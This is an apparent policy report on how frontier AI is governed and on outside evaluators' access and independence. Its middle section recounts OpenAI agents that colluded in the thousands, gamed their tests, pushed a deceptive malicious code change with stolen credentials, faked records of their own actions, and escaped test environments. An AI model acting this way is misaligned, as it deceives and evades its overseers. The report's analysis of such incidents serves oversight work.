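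Nuclear operators had unusually good reasons to police each other. Another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against every plant. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at someone else's reactor causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, and the contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor. Most operators were local monopolies in 1979, so they could teach each other to run plants better without losing customers.

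AI companies are in a partly similar position, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and a safety method may reveal something about how a company trains its models. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. A law could at least copy the shared liability. Thomas considers such a scheme but objects that it would need complicated insurance and would leave the companies to bargain over safety in private.

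### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. He ran Google DeepMind, so his own company's models would have been among the first it tested. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out these features:

- The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
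- Most of the money would come from industry, so that the body could attract excellent staff and pay for large-scale testing.
- Companies would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States.
- The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the companies, and would "eventually" write its own and keep them secret.
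- It could coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Altman and Musk praised it. Kahn reports that even Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licence, told people he preferred the plan to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported the same week that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC.

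Critics objected first to the funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the funding of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is fair only while membership is voluntary, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, while a company that owes a compulsory fee to a single body can't. Tech Trenches would use public money instead. That would remove the companies' influence over the budget but give influence to Congress, which has left the American testing centre short of money. A levy fixed in law seems better than either, because neither the companies nor a hostile administration could easily cut it.

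A second complaint is that the companies would help write the tests their own models take. Hassabis can reply that at first hardly anyone else knows how, and he does plan for independent tests "eventually". But the proposal doesn't specify when the body must stop consulting the companies, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Federal laboratories already employ people who understand pathogens and nuclear weapons, and they could write secret questions on those subjects from the start.

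The voluntary phase worries Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety nonprofit LawZero. He told Kahn at Fortune that he saw the practical case for it but wanted a precise plan for making the rules compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was harsher, arguing in the South African technology site TechCentral that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard." The best defence of a voluntary trial is that it shows whether the tests work before anybody's product depends on them. That is a good reason to hold one, and also to set an end date and let somebody outside the industry judge the results.

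Tech Trenches also fears that the rules would protect large companies from small ones. Training becomes more efficient every year, so start-ups will soon be able to build models that only the largest companies can build today, and will then have to pay for compliance. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and keep raising the threshold. Thomas adds that compliance would cost little compared with the billions of dollars spent on a frontier model. These replies answer the objection for now, but they may be less reassuring later. If a small company can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the body ought to test it, however burdensome the company finds this.

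The proposal's most serious gap is that it ties the review to release. In the break-ins of 2026, agents escaped from companies' test environments, and a review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent an accident during development. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to give evaluators access to models that companies use only internally, and to bind companies to provide that access for several years. They also want to certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, because a test result covers only one model at one point in time. Hassabis could accept both changes and keep the rest of his plan.

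It is less clear how well FINRA's methods would work for an AI body, which might have only a dozen members. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the market, but expelling Google from an AI body would disrupt millions of people's work. Thomas argues that a dozen companies are at least easier to watch, which is true, but the regulator would also need a penalty it is willing to use. A threat to suspend a single model would be more credible than a threat to expel the company that made it.

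### Amodei's agency and supervised self-regulation

Five weeks before Hassabis, Amodei had proposed stricter regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that transparency laws were right while the risks were vague, and that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He proposes an agency like the FAA, with compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could run the tests itself or authorize private organizations to do so, an option this report discusses later. It could then block a release, subject to protections against political favoritism.

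Thomas's plan falls between the two. Congress would create a new agency and require every frontier company to join a self-regulatory organisation under it, probably the existing Frontier Model Forum. The companies would help write the rules, and the agency would have the final say.

| | Hassabis | Thomas | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A standards body under federal oversight | An industry body, subject to a new agency | Government |
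| Who tests models | The standards body, with federal laboratories | The industry body or outside auditors | A government agency or authorised private testers |
| When it becomes compulsory | After a successful trial | From the start | From the start |
| Who can stop a release | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | The industry body, or the agency if it fails to act | Government |

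Thomas's best argument is about competition. If a company spends longer on testing, it releases its models later and may lose customers to a rival that tests less. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A body with compulsory membership removes both problems for its members, though it can't bind a Chinese company that doesn't need American customers.

Sacks called Amodei's agency a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long lines for approval while China went ahead (Fortune (2026)). The queue is a real risk if the agency is as small as the present testing centre, but more funding can shorten it. Hassabis's compulsory stage would also create a queue.

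The aviation analogy has a drawback that Amodei does not discuss. The FAA let Boeing's employees certify much of the MAX because it lacked the staff to do the work itself. An AI agency with the power to block releases would face the same shortage, in a field where expertise is even more concentrated. If it also delegated the work, it could end up close to Hassabis's plan, with the legal power to block releases but too little knowledge to use it. Amodei's plan is still safer, because a regulator with legal power can demand information rather than having to request it.

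### What companies did with earlier promises

The AI industry has tried self-regulation without a supervisor. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

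Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

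A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Some of the 16 companies, such as Adobe, also don't build frontier models. So the study doesn't show that companies broke half their promises, only that the public can't tell whether they kept them. That is nearly as bad for a system that relies on reputation, because a company gains little from keeping a promise that nobody can check.

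At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for handling the most severe risks. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most frameworks did not specify how much risk the company would tolerate or when it would pause.

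Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52 percent just by adopting the best practice found in each of its rivals' frameworks. Somebody in the industry already considered each of those practices feasible, so it is reasonable to expect them even of a young industry. A body like INPO spreads good practice between competitors, and the gap between 35 and 52 percent is a rough estimate of what the AI industry loses by not having one.

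The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published grades for companies' wider safety practices the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute's views may well have made it grade strictly, but they don't explain why some companies got much higher grades than others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

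In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. This was the most demanding promise any frontier company had made. Other companies copied parts of the policy, and Anthropic often cited it as proof that a company could bind itself to safety commitments and still compete.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." When it published the new policy, the company also said that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It said that the US government had turned against regulation, so other companies would not face similar limits, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve the strongest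 safeguards in the old policy, such as security that could keep out a determined foreign government.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals. The company would still consider delaying a model if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

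Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people. Others objected that Anthropic had used a promise to recruit staff and win trust, then withdrawn the promise when keeping it might become expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic, replied that the old one had never been as firm as people believed. It had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

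Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the world would still get dangerous models, from companies that might take less care. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and if all of them believe it, none will ever pause. Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the loss, so Thomas goes too far in writing that competition left it no choice. Still, few companies would accept that loss, and a safety policy shouldn't depend on finding one that will. Anthropic now draws much the same conclusion, and its *Policy* page states that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone."

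The change also shows a risk in laws that hold companies to their own frameworks. California's law lets a large developer rewrite the framework it has to follow, so a company can replace a strict promise with a weak one and still comply, as long as it discloses the change.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main response to the incidents of 2026 was another set of voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments.

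The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board hears from all of them and sees that problems get fixed.

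No law enforces the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. A company that openly took none of the steps would face only embarrassment, though one that falsely and publicly claimed to have taken them might break ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors.

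The Accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect because it asks for an outside check on whether the other promises are working. Its weakness is that the company controls most of the layers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described this difficulty at OpenAI two years earlier. The board relied on an internal safety group for information about risks, but the chief executive it was meant to supervise appointed the group's members. Caputo suggested that boards approve such appointments, protect the members from dismissal and set money aside for their work. The Accord requires none of these protections, and without them an internal team could be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he could remove even the members of an independent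 board committee that oversees him.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC. One of the vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner for years at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

Trump had said that the companies should police themselves, but the task force has sounded less trusting. Kupor told CNBC on October 12 that "We’re not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. According to the government-technology site MeriTalk, he wanted auditors to report to boards, while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws mostly apply after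 someone has been hurt, and they don't give officials the right to read a company's training logs.

The task force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. On October 15, they adopted a charter that gave them 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. They planned a system for companies to report incidents, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Nobody has explained what the government would do to a company that reported late.

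On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31 each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that none of these dates requires the auditors to finish any work. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the target date for the board committee meeting. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, so it may have to decide how far to rely on the companies before it has seen a completed audit.

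## What access and freedom to publish do outside evaluators need?

The White House Accord calls for companies to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator but, as Reuters noted, does not specify how the reviews should work. An evaluator's findings depend on what the company lets them see, and the public will hear about those findings only if the evaluator's contract allows publication.

### Levels of access

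The table lists types of access from easiest to hardest to get. Each row gives a safety claim that an evaluator could check with that access but not with the access in the rows above.

| What the evaluator can do | A claim that becomes checkable |
|---|---|
| Query the released model | The product refuses to help customers make a biological weapon |
| Test a model before release | The model was safe enough to release when the company decided to release it |
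| See its full reasoning and internals | The model behaved well in tests without recognising them as tests |
| Examine training records and code | No grader penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning |
| Interview staff | The testers had enough time, and no manager overruled their objections |
| Work inside as an employee would | The company follows its safety rules on ordinary days, when nobody has prepared for a visit |

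Outside evaluators can test a model through an ordinary account once it is released, but by then criminals can use it too. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early access also covers models that are never released to the public. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

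An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. The model's written reasoning may reveal this, and its activations may reveal it when the reasoning does not. Neither explains where a bad behavior came from, so the evaluator also needs the training records to trace it, as with Google's misplaced penalty.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. For example, OpenAI's testers reportedly had little time to test GPT-4o, which a table of test results would not have shown. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But an interviewer has to know what to ask, and the company usually chooses the documents. An evaluator who works inside the company can search its files, read staff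 messages and learn about problems in casual conversation, such as a safety check that has been failing for a week.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
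- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the whole company. The leading developers should reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Every conclusion below AAL-4 rests partly on the company's honesty. The scale measures assurance rather than access, and an evaluator who works in the company's offices but accepts whatever the staff say provides little assurance. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in recommending more audits. But the scale would be just as useful to a sceptic, because auditors who use it must state how much of a conclusion depends on trust.

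### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on a contract. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

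*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how about 700 of them joined an attack. Nobody had reported such behaviour on this scale before. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an evaluator with access only to OpenAI's products would never have encountered that model.

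OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, for six days in total. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they stayed until ten each night. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and talk to staff. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

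The extra visits changed the evidence a great deal. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the team then had about 1,300. Until the third visit, the team thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. A report written after the two planned days would probably have included this mistake.

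The team of three could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, three people reading full-time would need more than 20 years. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

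These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team checked what it could. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the agents under study had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first agent to analyse this didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

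Wijk and colleagues list several things that they could not establish:

- **Whether their analyst lied.** They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have caught one.
- **Whether the records were intact.** In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions. The fakes that the team found were small and obvious, but successful tampering might leave no trace.
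- **Whether they had seen everything.** They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. The team could study events from June 26 to July 13, but not the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, but the outside team didn't see it before publication and didn't check its claims.

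Soon after the attack, METR argued that outsiders investigating such incidents should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data to trace the behaviour to its cause. The August investigation only partly met this standard. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain a lot, but pursuing this was out of scope. The team could show that the agents had cooperated to cheat, but could not say whether OpenAI's next model would do the same.

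Even so, the investigation was a success by the standards of the time. OpenAI admitted the team without any legal duty to do so, and gave it more data when asked. The public learned far more about the agents' reasoning than OpenAI had first announced. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt worries such work will get harder. He had no strong reason to think the agents helping him would sabotage the investigation, but he doubts this will remain true of later models.

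### Promises and agreements

On September 12, less than three weeks after that report came out, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems. In the post quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly pledged to adopt the idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. People in the field call such outsiders embedded evaluators.

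Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions, some of which the forum's AEF-1 standard turns into contract terms:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. No frontier company should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
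2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish, subject only to a time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
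5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and should be able to talk candidly to staff one to one.

The same day, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now. Anthropic announced the choice before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings, so nobody could yet tell whether the arrangement met the pledge.

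Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is much more specific. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the third also get access like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first.

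OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their work:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
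- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on Reuters, Mowshowitz and two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

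| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Period | Pledged as permanent | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Code, data, training results and saved copies of models, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
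| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. In October METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work.

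Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Only two seemed to her to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Few employees will want to start one, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outside evaluators.

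OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and Apollo's access is deep where it exists. It includes the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, which an evaluator would need to find a misplaced penalty like Google's. But an employee can follow a suspicion into a different model or an earlier month, while Apollo would have to negotiate for that access.

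Anthropic's pledge isn't fully tested either. The company compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas no law would stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. This looked inconsistent with their September statements, in which Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI supported their "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

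The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, since an evaluator with access like an employee's could learn how a company trains its best model and later take a job with a competitor. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. That might protect secrets, but no engineer would speak frankly with a colleague from the security team in the room. Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, and very few groups have the skill to replace METR.

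Evaluators worry that a company with the final say over a report will remove whatever embarrasses it. A contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies treat most of what happens inside them as confidential, so such a clause can cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

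A new evaluator may well misunderstand a result, but the company can correct the mistake by commenting on a draft and doesn't need a veto. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood that summer did not match its account of its standard practice. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. They agreed to those terms and said they expected more openness in future.

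METR's earlier work shows that companies and evaluators can handle secrets better than this. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of its report on sabotage risk. METR (2025) then told readers, who could see only the redacted version, that the redactions were justified on balance. After reviewing OpenAI's safety testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss the same year, METR (2025) disclosed that it had made one material edit at OpenAI's request. The edit removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and didn't change METR's conclusions.

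The hard cases are facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. For example, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR. The architecture is valuable to competitors, but it may also determine how much of a model's thinking appears in text that people can read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture must infer this from the model's behaviour. OpenAI similarly redacted some context about how it had trained the research model in the Hugging Face attack. That context might have helped explain the agents' persistence.

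A workable redaction rule would combine the better parts of these arrangements:

- **A short, closed list of grounds.** The open letter's list is intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. "Confidential" by itself should not be enough, and neither should "unfavourable".
- **A deadline.** If the company has not justified a redaction within, say, 30 days, the evaluator publishes. A report on an unrepaired security flaw could wait longer, but with a final date.
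- **Protected conclusions.** The company can remove a detail but can't change or delete the evaluator's judgement.
- **Visible gaps.** The evaluator can say that something is missing, why the company removed it and how much it weakens the conclusion.
- **A full copy for someone with authority.** Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing complete reports with boards and, in some cases, regulators.
- **A neutral referee.** When the two sides disagree about whether something is really a trade secret, someone whom neither side pays should decide.

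METR's agreement with Anthropic already limits redactions to narrow grounds, gives Anthropic no veto over findings, and lets METR challenge redactions publicly. The Hugging Face report had visible gaps. For instance, OpenAI limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases other passages and marks the paraphrases. None of the published terms mentions a neutral referee, and a government body that can keep secrets would be the obvious choice.

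Apollo's agreement shows why the rule should also cover conversations. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can check this and publish it if it has the monitoring logs, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation if the two weeks fall outside the agreed period. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. It is fair to protect OpenAI from rumours, but readers learn very little from a refusal because OpenAI might refuse to confirm a true story as well as a false one.

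Even a good rule would leave companies with some influence. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". As long as a company can decide whether to invite an evaluator back, the evaluator has a reason to be gentle, whatever the contract says about editorial control. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

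### From access to evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning about all these agreements. If a company truthfully announces that six outsiders spent four months in its offices, this shows only that they had a chance to find out whether its models are safe, though the public may take it as a sign that they are.

Evaluators first need to know how the material they have relates to the material they haven't seen. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript in their collection. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the messages. If a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, about ten of the 100 would have been untraceable. They could not have run this check with only the transcripts OpenAI first selected,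 because they needed the messages as an independent record.

An evaluation must also be able to produce unfavorable results. Among other claims, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. Reading thousands of ordinary transcripts and finding nothing would be weak support, since a monitor that never works also finds nothing. A better test would plant, say, 200 examples of such reasoning among ordinary records and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 190, Apollo can report a detection rate of 95 percent for examples of that kind. Models may still hide their reasoning in ways the planted examples don't cover, so the evaluator has to be free to choose the examples and add new ones.

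Good evidence also goes out of date. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. They found flaws, and OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this when they published in October. An evaluator with permanent access could have checked the fixes.

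## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

An evaluator with full access and a right to publish may still write a lenient report, hoping the company will invite it back. The best evidence on how much this matters and what can be done about it comes from pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, samples the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

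Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. This happened even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and left one group under the old rules. For the other group they made these changes over two years:

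- A lottery decided which firm audited each plant.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised money for.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

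Near the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups. For particles in smoke, auditors under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, including 73 percent that were just below it. The engineers found 59 percent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant complying, compared with about 5 percent under the new rules.

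In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the new rules worked by changing how firms behaved rather than by attracting more honest ones. Finding auditors of good character would probably not have fixed the old system.

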